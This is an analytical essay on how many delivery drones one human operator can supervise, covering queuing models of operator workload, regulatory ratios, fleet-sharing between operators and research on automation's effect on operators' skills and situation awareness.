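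When a lost link returns, the drone should continue its contingency action until someone has checked its position, charge and current action and accepted control again, rather than go straight back to its previous mode. The operator also needs to find out what the drone did while it was disconnected. Commands need an expiry time, because one sent two minutes earlier might arrive late and send the drone towards a customer it no longer has the battery to reach.

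## How many drones one operator can supervise

An operator can answer a takeover request at once only if no other drone already needs help. This becomes less likely as the operator supervises more drones, so the number of drones per operator affects which decisions a company can leave to people. A company will need more operators if they approve every drop than if they deal only with faults.

### A first estimate

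Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run at the same time. A simple estimate uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a drone can carry on acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it, including the time to work out what is happening.

Suppose an operator has just finished helping one drone. Until the neglect time runs out, the operator is free to help others, and each of them takes one interaction time. The operator can therefore help as many other drones as there are interaction times in the neglect time. Counting the first drone as well gives:

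*N = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose each delivery drone needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. Its neglect time is the remaining 19.5 minutes, or 1,170 seconds. The fan-out is 1,170 / 30 + 1, or 40 drones.

Forty is an upper limit, and no company should aim for it. Helping forty drones for 30 seconds each takes the whole 20 minutes, so the operator would have no free time and would keep up only if no two drones needed help at once. But the formula is useful for comparing improvements. The fan-out would double to 80 if a better display halved the help to 15 seconds, or if better software made each drone need help half as often.

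Mary Cummings and her colleagues corrected the estimate for the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of it and hasn't noticed that it needs anything. (It waits while the operator thinks, too, but interaction time already covers that.) The corrected formula is:

*N = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + wait to be noticed) + 1*

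If the drones in the example wait 20 seconds in the queue and 10 seconds to be noticed, the fan-out falls to 1,170 / 60 + 1, or about 20. This correction is a rule of thumb, because it counts waiting as if it took up the operator's time, but an operator can help one drone while another waits. The queue also gets longer as the fleet grows, so estimating the wait requires an assumed fleet size and a model of the queue.

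### The operator as a queue

NASA researchers published such a model in 2025. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, treat the operator like a single clerk at a counter. Tasks arrive at random, the operator handles them one at a time, and the rest wait. Utilisation is the share of time the operator spends actively handling tasks:

*utilisation = arrival rate × mean service time*

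If a task arrives every 60 seconds on average and takes 15 seconds, utilisation is 25%. The chance that a new task has to wait is also 25%, because that is how often the operator is busy. The model gives the mean wait as:

*mean wait = mean service time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)*

As utilisation rises, the wait grows slowly at first and then very fast. At 50% utilisation, the average task waits as long as it takes to handle one task, and at 90% it waits nine times as long.

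Saephan and Sadler cite findings that operators perform worse when utilisation drops below 40% or rises above 70%. The lower limit comes from a 2007 paper on supervising autonomous vehicles, and the upper limit from work published in 1978 and 1980, some of it about air traffic controllers. Saephan and Sadler are not sure that this range applies to m:N operations, and suspect that the best range depends heavily on the job. The 40–70% range is a reasonable starting point for a design, but a company should test it on its own operators.

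They applied the model to radio calls from an earlier simulation. Twelve licensed pilots had each supervised either 4 or 12 simulated air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. These were passenger aircraft, not delivery drones, and the pilots had to ask air traffic controllers for permission to depart, arrive and cross controlled airspace. Saephan and Sadler timed 1,075 of the calls, then simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size from 4 to 12:

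| | 4 air taxis | 8 air taxis | 12 air taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a call | 14.7 s | 14.2 s | 13.8 s |
| Utilisation | 28% | 55% | 80% |
| Mean wait | 6 s | 17 s | 56 s |
| Chance of no wait | 72% | 45% | 20% |
| Longest queue in a session, on average | 1.4 calls | 2.9 calls | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the fleet made the wait almost ten times as long. Utilisation was between 40% and 70% with 6 to 10 aircraft. In one simulated session with 12 aircraft, the pilot handled calls for eleven and a half minutes without a break. This is consistent with the real pilots' earlier ratings of their workload with 12 aircraft, which were close to the top of the scale.

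The 56-second wait is less certain than the call times because it was calculated from the formula, not measured. The formula is meant for service times that vary widely, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. The measured calls varied less, with a mean of 13.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds for 12 aircraft. Queues are shorter when task lengths vary less, and a standard correction for this would reduce the wait to about 32 seconds.

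The simulation also assumes that the pilot starts the next call the instant the last one ends. Saephan and Sadler admit this is unrealistic, and it makes the result too optimistic. If switching to another aircraft took just 2 seconds, utilisation with 12 aircraft would rise from 80% to 92%, and the mean wait under the formula would be nearly three minutes. Near full utilisation, small measurement errors produce large errors in the calculated wait, so a company has good reason to keep utilisation well below 100% even if it trusts its data.

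### Sixteen drones or 28

The delivery drones in the earlier example each need 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. Each drone therefore adds 2.5 percentage points to the operator's utilisation:

| Drones | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40% | 20 s |
| 28 | 70% | 70 s |
| 36 | 90% | 270 s |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If the 40% and 70% limits are right, this operator should have between 16 and 28 drones. But the limits describe the operator's performance, not how long a drone can wait. With 16 drones, the fewest that would keep the operator busy enough, the average drone already waits 20 seconds, which may be too long.

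A 20-second wait for the operator hardly matters when a drone is holding at 300 feet above a garden. But in the earlier collision example, a helicopter detected at 4 km arrived in 50 seconds, and avoiding it with the operator's approval took 28 seconds. With 16 drones, the average wait of 20 seconds raises the total to 48 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds to spare. With 28 drones, the total is 98 seconds, and the approval arrives far too late.

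The design should also be based on how many requests wait too long, not on the average wait. A drone can wait up to 22 seconds. Under the model, 26% of requests would wait longer than that in the 16-drone fleet, and 56% would in the 28-drone fleet. Even with only four drones per operator, about 5% of requests would wait too long.

The company could let urgent alerts interrupt whatever the operator is doing, so that an urgent alert waits only when the operator is already dealing with another one. If one task in 20 were urgent, about 1% of urgent alerts in the 16-drone fleet would wait more than 22 seconds. This is a big improvement, but 1% is still too many when a delay could lead to a collision, and the operator has to return to the interrupted task afterwards. A company with any sizeable fleet will probably have to let the drone avoid the helicopter by itself, even where an operator supervising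 only that drone would have had time to approve the manoeuvre.

### When every drone asks at once

The model also assumes that requests are independent, so one drone's request doesn't make another's more likely. This is roughly true when the cause is a loose propeller or a dog in a garden, but not when it is a storm that affects many drones at once.

Suppose a storm reaches the area and all 16 drones need new routes at the same moment. The operator starts on the first one immediately and the second after 30 seconds. The last waits for the other 15, which takes 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes. The average wait is 225 seconds.

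If nothing else happens in those 20 minutes, the operator has spent 480 of the 1,200 seconds on the drones, so utilisation is still 40%. But when the work arrives together, the mean wait is more than ten times the 20 seconds it was when the same workload was spread out. A company that monitored only its operators' average utilisation would not detect these longer waits.

Saephan and Sadler noticed a milder version of this in their air taxi sessions. Among sessions with the same number of aircraft, those with the lowest utilisation often had the longest queues, because calls came in bunches with quiet periods in between.

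Seven and a half minutes is more than a third of a 20-minute flight. Waiting can also make each task harder, because by the time the operator reaches the last drone, it may have too little charge for a detour that would have worked at the start. Hiring more operators would be expensive for a problem that occurs on a few afternoons a year. Letting the operator give one order to all 16 drones would be better. If the operator could check and send that order in a minute, no drone would wait longer than that. The drones also need a contingency action in case no order comes.

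Common causes like this should probably limit fleet size more often than routine requests do. Besides storms, they include closed airspace, a failed phone mast, and a faulty software update. For each one, the company can estimate how many drones it would affect, how long the operator would need to deal with them, and how long the last drone could safely wait.

### What companies have tested and regulators have approved

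Published ratios run from 1:6 to 1:100, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Drones per operator | Where | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anzen Unmanned, US | Largest number in FAA-funded tests |
| 16 | Wing, US, early 2025 | Reported ratio |
| 32 | Wing, US, May 2026 | Approved limit under the air carrier rules |
| 50 | Wing, Australia | Approved limit |
| 76 | Wing simulator | Average in an experiment |
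| 100 | Wing, US | Limit in a waiver that excludes paid delivery out of the operator's sight |

The six-drone figure comes from a project in which Anzen Unmanned, a consulting firm, worked out minimum standards for one operator supervising several drones BVLOS. Scheff and colleagues report that the firm used simulations and flight tests to check that an operator could handle up to six drones without too much workload, both in normal flight and when things went wrong. However, each drone had its own ground station, so the operator had to look after up to six devices, and the result may depend as much on the equipment as on the operator. Scheff and colleagues expect the demands on the operator to change significantly when the operator controls the whole fleet from one screen.

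Wing's ratio of one pilot to 16 drones, which Scheff and colleagues reported in February 2025, is out of date. In May 2026, Raju gave the company's US ratio as 1:32 under Part 135, the rules for air carriers, with a limit of six "nests" (the bases where drones park and charge) per pilot. In Australia, the ratio is 1:50 with no limit on nests. Warwick confirms in *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion* that the Australian limit counts drones in the air at one time, so the company can own many more.

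Raju also lists a ratio of 1:100 under Part 107, the main US rule for small drones. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), in force since September 2025, lets one Wing pilot fly up to 100 drones, but it forbids carrying other people's property for payment on flights beyond the pilot's sight. It also requires enough human observers to help the pilot by watching the sky for at least two miles around the drones. Because of these limits, the ratio does not represent the state of the art in delivery. An earlier *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) from the FAA, which ran from May to August, allowed 50 drones per pilot, and only in places closed to everyone not taking part.

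An approval shows that a regulator accepted the company's safety case, including its software and procedures. It is not a measurement of what operators can do, and the company may usually fly fewer drones than the limit allows. (The limits on a company's whole fleet in the proposed Part 108 rule are a separate matter.)

The approvals imply that Wing's drones need little attention. To keep utilisation at or below 70%, an operator supervising 32 drones could spend no more than 26 seconds on each drone in every 20 minutes. With 50 drones, the limit is about 17 seconds. If operators had to approve each drop from a picture, that task alone might take most of the time available for each drone.

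### Does the number of drones matter?

Some researchers think the ratio of drones to operators is the wrong thing to limit. The strongest evidence comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Oregon State University and Wing. Six Wing pilots used the company's normal delivery screens to supervise simulated drones across an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth.

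Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions. In one, about 30 drones were in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 nests. In the other, an average of 76 drones, with a peak of 96, flew from 24 nests. Every session included quiet periods, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, an encounter with two, and worsening weather that should have led the pilot to pause deliveries.

The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. An algorithm turned these measurements into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as overload. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets. The pilots had good situation awareness overall.

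Adams and colleagues had expected the number of drones to make little difference, but the model they built beforehand predicted overload in both conditions. Existing modelling software added the same amount of workload for every extra drone. They replaced this with a curve that flattens out, because people can scan a screen efficiently:

*w = a(1 + r ln n)*

Here *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r* sets how fast workload grows as drones are added. The value used for *r*, 0.5, is based on earlier research. With that value, going from 30 drones to 76 raises workload by about 17%, while the old method would have multiplied it by two and a half. With the crewed aircraft and the weather included, the predicted scores were 78 and 92. The real pilots scored below 60, so even the new formula overestimated their workload.

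The pilots' attention suggests why, since they spent most of their time looking at the display of crewed aircraft rather than the one showing their own drones. The service area was the same size in every session, so there was no reason for more helicopters to enter it with 76 drones than with 30. Most of the pilots' tasks came from the airspace, so the rate at which tasks arrived did not grow with the fleet. Wing likewise says that individual flights in its system need no human interaction.

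Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. They tested only six pilots, all of whom worked for Wing, and a difference that fails to reach significance may still exist. Every pilot did the large-fleet session second, so practice could have made it easier. None of the encounters with crewed aircraft should have required a pause in deliveries.

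The weather task produced the most worrying result. A line of text changed to show bad weather a little over two minutes into a ten-minute period, and pilots often took some time to notice. A few had still not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them several minutes later, probably because they had not seen the change. The text stood in for Wing's usual weather tools, which may be harder to miss. But a pilot who misses bad weather is not supervising the fleet well, even with a comfortable workload score, and the lapse affects more drones when 76 are in the air.

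A later paper from the same group supports the main finding. In *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) modelled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. They concluded that the number of drones had a small effect on workload, and that the mental and visual demands of particular tasks mattered more. The two papers share authors and a setting, so they are not really independent evidence.

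*Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, a study by Zhang, Chen and other university and NASA researchers, also compared fleet sizes. Ten people with drone experience watched videos of 6 or 12 drones making deliveries. They rated the workload slightly higher with 12 drones (10.3 against 8.8), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). Fleet size did not significantly change which tasks they wanted to automate, but how much they trusted the automation mattered for the departure, delivery and return stages.

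This study does not strengthen the case for large fleets. Participants watched a video instead of flying drones, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not have conveyed the work properly. They also suggest that six drones might already have been too many. One participant said that "6 is already a lot" and put the cutoff at four. The study also had so few participants that it had a poor chance of detecting real effects.

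### Talking takes time

According to the m:N Working Group's summary of its July 2025 meeting, Julie Adams compared three kinds of operation there, including swarms, to explain why some fleets overload people and others don't. She attributed the changes in workload and performance to communication requirements rather than the number of drones. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* limits this finding to "this particular set of operations", a restriction that later accounts tend to omit.

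The air taxi simulation fits her explanation. Its pilots were close to their limit with 12 aircraft, while Wing's were comfortable with 76. A pilot can check a map of 76 drones at a glance but can hold only one conversation at a time, and each air taxi took up about 80 seconds of radio time in every 20 minutes.

It also shows a gap in the Wing experiment. The company's pilots normally communicate with staff at the nests, but in the experiment they did not, so Adams and colleagues removed the demand that she considers most important. The experiment is good evidence that a pilot can watch 76 drones, but weaker evidence that the pilot could also take calls from 24 nests.

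A delivery company can reduce this communication load without changing the number of drones per operator. Nest staff could report a damaged drone by pressing a button that grounds it, and the operator would read the reason later. Drones that fly low and exchange flight plans through software already avoid most of the radio calls that air taxis would need. But the remaining calls may come at the worst time, since the police, the customer and nest staff might all want to speak to the same operator after an accident.

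In DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026), Samantha Emerson of Aptima says the number of drones one operator can supervise depends on factors including the amount of other air traffic, the size of the area monitored and the operator's role. This seems right, and it makes a single national limit on drones per operator hard to justify. An operator with 20 drones near a busy heliport could have a harder job than one with 60 over quiet suburbs.

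Even if Adams is right, the number of drones still matters in two ways. Work that each drone requires individually, such as approving a drop, grows in proportion to the fleet. A larger fleet also means more drones waiting when a common cause affects all of them. The Wing experiment tested neither effect, because individual drones needed no approvals and one command paused the whole service.

### Sharing a fleet between operators

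So far, each operator has had a separate fleet. In an m:N team, a drone's request can go to any operator who is free. Saephan and Sadler point out that a queue with several servers would describe this. Applied to the drones that need 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes, it gives these mean waits:

| Operators sharing one queue | 16 drones each | 28 drones each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 s | 70 s |
| 2 | 6 s | 29 s |
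| 5 | 0.6 s | 8 s |

When operators share a pool of drones, waits fall because a drone no longer has to wait for one operator while another is idle. Each operator is as busy as before. A drone waits less when five operators share 140 drones, an average of 28 per operator, than when one operator supervises 16.

But the table is based on the assumption that any operator can help any drone equally quickly. An operator who is new to a drone must find out where it is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. Suppose this adds 10 seconds to every task in a two-person team that shares its drones. With 16 drones per operator, the average time from the request to the end of the help is 56 seconds, compared with 50 when the operators work separately. With 28 drones each, sharing raises the average from 100 seconds to about 310, because the extra work increases utilisation from 70% to 93%.

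It is better for each operator to keep a regular group of drones and pass on a request only when busy. Most requests then go to someone who already knows the drone, and only those passed on require extra work. This also gives each drone a named person in charge.

Besides taking time, a handoff can occupy two people, because the person giving up the drone may have to stop and explain the situation. Details get lost, such as a customer's warning that the gate is locked. The system also has to verify that the new operator is allowed to command the drone, a difficulty that Chris Lyman of the US Army raised at the July 2025 meeting. A screen showing the drone's recent history, its remaining charge and the reason for its request would reduce the explaining, though the new operator would still have to read it.

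In the plan from NASA's Langley centre that Mike Politowicz presented at the same meeting, an operator can pass an "unhealthy" drone to a colleague, who concentrates on it while the first operator looks after the rest. The decision depends partly on whether the problem needs sustained attention. A handoff makes little sense for a 30-second task, since explaining it could take as long as doing it. If a drone has a failing motor and needs ten minutes of care, the explanation takes little time in comparison.

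The opposite approach would leave the unhealthy drone with the operator who noticed the problem and hand the healthy ones to a colleague. That operator already understands what is wrong, and healthy drones need hardly any explanation. However, the colleague could receive 15 or more drones at once, doubling the number they supervise. The Langley approach is probably better when the fault is easy to describe, and the opposite approach when the first operator is already handling an emergency.

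A hypothetical case from Scheff and colleagues shows how quickly a team can lose its spare capacity. Five operators each supervise ten drones that are looking for wildfires. A light aircraft flies through two of the operators' areas, and those two have to reroute seven drones between them, agree on how to recover the survey and then send the drones back. Scheff and colleagues estimate that this takes ten minutes. If the two operators handed over their other 13 drones, the other three operators would have about 14 each.

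That works because three of the five were free. In the storm example, if the storm affected only one operator's 16 drones and four colleagues could help, the last drone would wait about 90 seconds instead of 450, even if each transferred task took 10 seconds longer. If the storm covered the whole city and affected all 80 of the team's drones, the last would again wait 450 seconds, because no operator would be free to help. A company with several cities could put operators from different cities in the same team, so that one storm is unlikely to affect everyone's drones. But operators would then be helping in places they know less well, and each handoff would take longer.

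## How operators perform as the drone does more

An operator who has time to help a drone may still not be ready to. As drones do more by themselves, their operators see less, decide less and practise less, so they may do badly on the rare flight that needs a person.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard to avoid, writing about industrial plants with some examples from airliner cockpits. Engineers often automated a plant because they considered its operators unreliable, but still expected them to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought only someone already controlling the plant could do that job well.

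### What watching does to an operator

People soon stop paying attention when little happens. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour, and a delivery operator's shift is much longer. She concluded that operators have to rely on an alarm to detect problems. But someone must then notice if the alarm stops working, and an operator who has had no trouble for months probably won't. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

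Poor vigilance may partly explain why some of Wing's pilots missed the change in the weather during their hour-long sessions, though even an alert person can overlook one line of text. Marchbank reports in *The unseen hand* that Alan Hobbs, who studies human factors at San Jose State University and NASA, also warns that a drone pilot may be startled when monotony suddenly gives way to an emergency. Hobbs wonders whether comfortable chairs and soft lighting are right for a remote control room.

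Overreliance means accepting what the automation does when a check would have caught a mistake. Reliable automation encourages overreliance. If software judges 999 gardens in 1,000 correctly, an operator who studies every picture finds nothing wrong 999 times, and may reasonably start to look less closely. Operators can also rely too much on software they don't trust. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which a heavy workload led people to use automation even when they had little trust in it. An operator with three alerts open might approve a doubtful landing spot because there is no time to examine it.

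Skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge writes that people lose the finer parts of manual control in particular, such as judging how strongly to correct and when. An operator who has not steered a drone for months might overcorrect and set it swinging, then be unable to tell whether the swinging comes from a faulty motor or their own steering. The drone is also usually harder to fly than normal when an operator takes over, because something has gone wrong with it.

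Operators also forget what they know about the system if they rarely use that knowledge. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack that experience. A delivery company already faces this problem if it hires operators who have never flown a drone by hand.

Better drones make the problem worse by giving operators less practice at steering. Suppose an operator supervises 32 drones on 20-minute flights, which is 96 flights an hour or 768 in an eight-hour shift. If one flight in 10,000 needs someone to steer it, the operator will steer about once every 13 shifts. If better software reduces that to one flight in 100,000, the operator will steer about once every 130 shifts, or every six months. The better software cuts both the company's need for the operator's skill and the operator's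 practice by 90%.

Marchbank describes the 2021 crash of a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone, whose pilot's workstation froze 14 hours into the flight. The drone could return to base by itself, but the pilot did not cut the link to it, so it arrived too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Investigators found that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link. The automatic return worked properly only if a person knew to take this unusual step, which few pilots would get to practise in normal work. The crash does not prove that automation had weakened the pilot's skills.

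Operators can lose situation awareness much faster than skill. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator asked to take over a drone may have only seconds. Automation can also mask a growing fault by correcting for it. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the flight computer can drive it harder, so the drone stays level and the operator's map looks normal until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than decline gradually and unnoticed.

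People who have been watching automation do badly when they have to take over from it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and the program then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept.

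Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working on the information to passively receiving it. This can happen within a single session, long before anyone's skills fade, so hiring experienced pilots would not necessarily prevent it. Their result encouraged researchers to look for a medium degree of automation that would bring most of the benefits and keep people involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes this hope but says the few studies that had tested it gave mixed results.

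### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tried to get a clearer answer in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. Each had compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a particular function, or if it went further along the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action. For each experiment, they calculated how closely the results followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were:

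| Measure | Average correlation | With more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Lower |
| Workload | −0.24 | Lower, but with weaker evidence |

Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation helped choose the action rather than only analysing information. In the NASA airspace closure, it would probably be more likely with software that picks a detour for each of the four affected drones than with software that only highlights them.

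The correlations are based on ranks, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size. A correlation of −0.34 could mean that people take half a second longer to recover, or that they crash much more often. The experiments also had conflicting results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people did a simulated control task, and their situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation.

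Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex work. In a reply to David Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems "differ in kind as opposed to degree", and that experimental data are a poor basis for predicting performance in complex ones. Their later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), reported a test with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make crews significantly worse at handling a failure, and it improved their situation awareness by the study's measure.

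Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system helping the crew kept working, so it would not be surprising if it helped them deal with the fault.

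They also objected that the experiment, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect a real difference, and that it didn't measure routine performance. They criticized the situation awareness test because it asked crews which readings were important, and a crew could know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, with more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

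The point about the valve is convincing, and it matters for deliveries. If the authorities close some airspace and the rerouting software works, the nuclear experiment is probably the better guide, and more automation should help. If the software sends a drone into the closed area, the 2014 analysis is more relevant, though not a close match. It measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely, whereas a delivery operator is more likely to face software that keeps running but is wrong, which gives less warning.

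Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the evidence from real workplaces is thin. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open. They also acknowledge that one of their 18 experiments, on routing drones, conflicted with the lumberjack effect. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found no penalty in railway signalling either. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the study tested disruption to the railway, not failure of the automation, so it has the same limitation as the nuclear study.

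Even if the lumberjack effect is real, a company should not necessarily automate less, because more automation may also make failures rarer. Suppose one version of a drone needs rescuing on one flight in 1,000, and its practised operator succeeds 95% of the time. A more automated version needs rescuing on one flight in 10,000, but its out-of-practice operator succeeds only 70% of the time. In 100,000 flights, the first version has 100 emergencies and five failed rescues, while the second has ten emergencies and three failed rescues. The second version is safer even though its operator is six times as likely to fail in an emergency, and it would remain safer as long as the operator failed less than half the time.

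If the new software is only twice as reliable, the comparison reverses, with 50 emergencies and 15 failed rescues. A company therefore needs to know both how often the drone fails and how well its operators cope when it does. Most companies will find the first much easier to measure, because a normal day's flying provides evidence about the drone but hardly any about rescues.

### Experiments that varied the drone's autonomy

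Little of the research on drone operators is about deliveries. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, reviewed about 100 papers for a study of pilots who control several drones. Most of the papers covered surveillance, reconnaissance, finding targets or searching.

The closest simulation to a delivery service is by Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022), in *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*. Pilots supervised small drones carrying packages, and airspace closed unexpectedly, so several drones needed new routes at once. The NASA-led team varied the number of drones affected and how much the software helped with rerouting. Some scenarios had terrain in the way. With automated help, pilots responded faster, made more efficient detours and reported a significantly lower workload. But they were no better at keeping drones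 out of the closed airspace, because they nearly always managed that without help.

A test in which almost everyone succeeds cannot show which arrangement is safer. More drones or less warning might have revealed a difference. The results also show how software helps with a closure, but not whether pilots would notice if it suggested a bad route.

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the pilots gave spoken commands from another location to a researcher, who entered them. Describing a detour probably takes longer than accepting one, so this setup may have exaggerated how much time the software saved. Sadler and colleagues considered the setup an effective way to collect data remotely, and the lower workload is still encouraging.

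*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports on real flights between medical and test sites in upstate New York. Two pilots flew a long-range drone 16 times within sight and three times beyond it. The researchers treated the flights within sight as low autonomy and those beyond it as high autonomy. Waypoint deviation, their measure of how far the drone strayed from its route, was 71% lower on the high-autonomy flights.

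This improvement cannot be credited to autonomy alone. The flights beyond sight followed straight lines, while the others followed large loops. The researchers measured deviation by how much the drone's direction varied, and a drone that follows a loop perfectly still has to turn through every direction. The straight flights would therefore show less deviation even if the drone followed both routes equally well. They also had 17.6% weaker headwinds.

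Three flights are too few to draw conclusions from, and one of them was an outlier. For the drone's performance, statistical power (the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size) was between 8% and 24%, so the study would usually have missed such an effect. The researchers reported percentage differences without testing their significance. They also reported that the high-autonomy flights covered 20.6% more distance for their flight time but were 22% slower, which is hard to reconcile because speed is distance divided by time.

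The pilots performed about equally well in both conditions. Observers rated their situation awareness as highly effective on every flight beyond sight, and almost as good on the others. The pilots' ratings for keeping to the route were about 5% lower beyond sight. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. All the flights took place in good weather. They were also routine flights with two qualified pilots, so they did not test how well people take over after something fails.

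Rebensky and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, though their task was military reconnaissance, not delivery. They analysed results from 41 people, each of whom worked with four simulated drones. The drones flew themselves and photographed soldiers, and someone then had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. Each person did a five-minute mission under each of four arrangements:

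- Manual: the person chose the label.
- Advice: the drone suggested a label, but the person still had to select one.
- Consent: the drone filled in the label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- Veto: the drone filled in and filed the label, and the person could correct it afterwards.

At the end of each mission, the person chose a route without enemies for a convoy.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
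|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Operators were significantly more accurate and had significantly lower workload and stress with consent and veto than with manual control and advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other. Advice was hardly better than manual control, apparently because operators still had to do the whole task and also had to check a suggestion.

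In each mission where the drones did the labelling, they missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. As the drones' autonomy increased, people left more of the wrong labels uncorrected. Under veto, they left the most uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. Overall accuracy hardly suffered because the drones were usually right. Working alone, the drones would have identified 22 of the 26 targets correctly, or about 85%. A person's help under consent or veto raised that total by only about one target.

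Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent, which is reasonable, but its advantage over veto is modest, and there were too few wrong routes to conclude much from them. The researchers also excluded six people who were far from average in how much they trusted the drones or how often they took their own pictures. This is a problem for studying overreliance, because people with unusual levels of trust may be the most likely to rely on a drone too much or too little.

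The "veto" arrangement was at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then reports. A person can correct a map label afterwards but can't undo the harm if a parcel hits someone. If people also miss more mistakes under this arrangement, it would be a poor choice for releasing parcels.

In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues studied how a single operator chooses between ways of controlling a drone, for rescue and surveillance rather than delivery. One interface let people give the drone high-level tasks, and the other let them steer it remotely with some assistance. People tended to complete more tasks with the high-level interface, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using hidden Markov models, which infer a person's underlying strategy from a sequence of actions, the researchers found that people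 trained to use both kinds of control were worse at choosing the right one at the right time than people trained only to supervise.

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) simulated firefighting with several small drones and found no significant difference between working with and without an automated assistant. Their simulation was exploratory, so it does not rule out a benefit.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports a study of an automated ground vehicle that carried supplies while a drone flew about ten seconds ahead as its lookout. Thirty-three people watched videos from the vehicle and the drone. In one mission, the vehicle made all the decisions. In the other, it stopped at possible obstacles and asked whether to continue or hand over control. People felt more responsible when it asked them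 (3.9 against 2.9 on a seven-point scale) but did not report a higher mental workload. They rated the system as less reliable when it asked (4.7 against 5.1).

When the drone's picture showed an obstacle that the vehicle's camera did not, people chose to take over 32% of the time, compared with 8% when the pictures agreed. In the scenes analysed, the path was clear by the time the vehicle arrived, so the conflicting pictures led to many unnecessary takeovers. They did not significantly slow people's decisions.

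The scene ended as soon as someone took over, so the thesis cannot show whether watching had made people worse at driving. It also gives a reason to be cautious about self-reported awareness. Participants rated their ability to perceive, understand and respond to events at about 5 out of 7 on average, yet two of them said afterwards that they thought the drone was following the vehicle, when it had been flying ahead all along.

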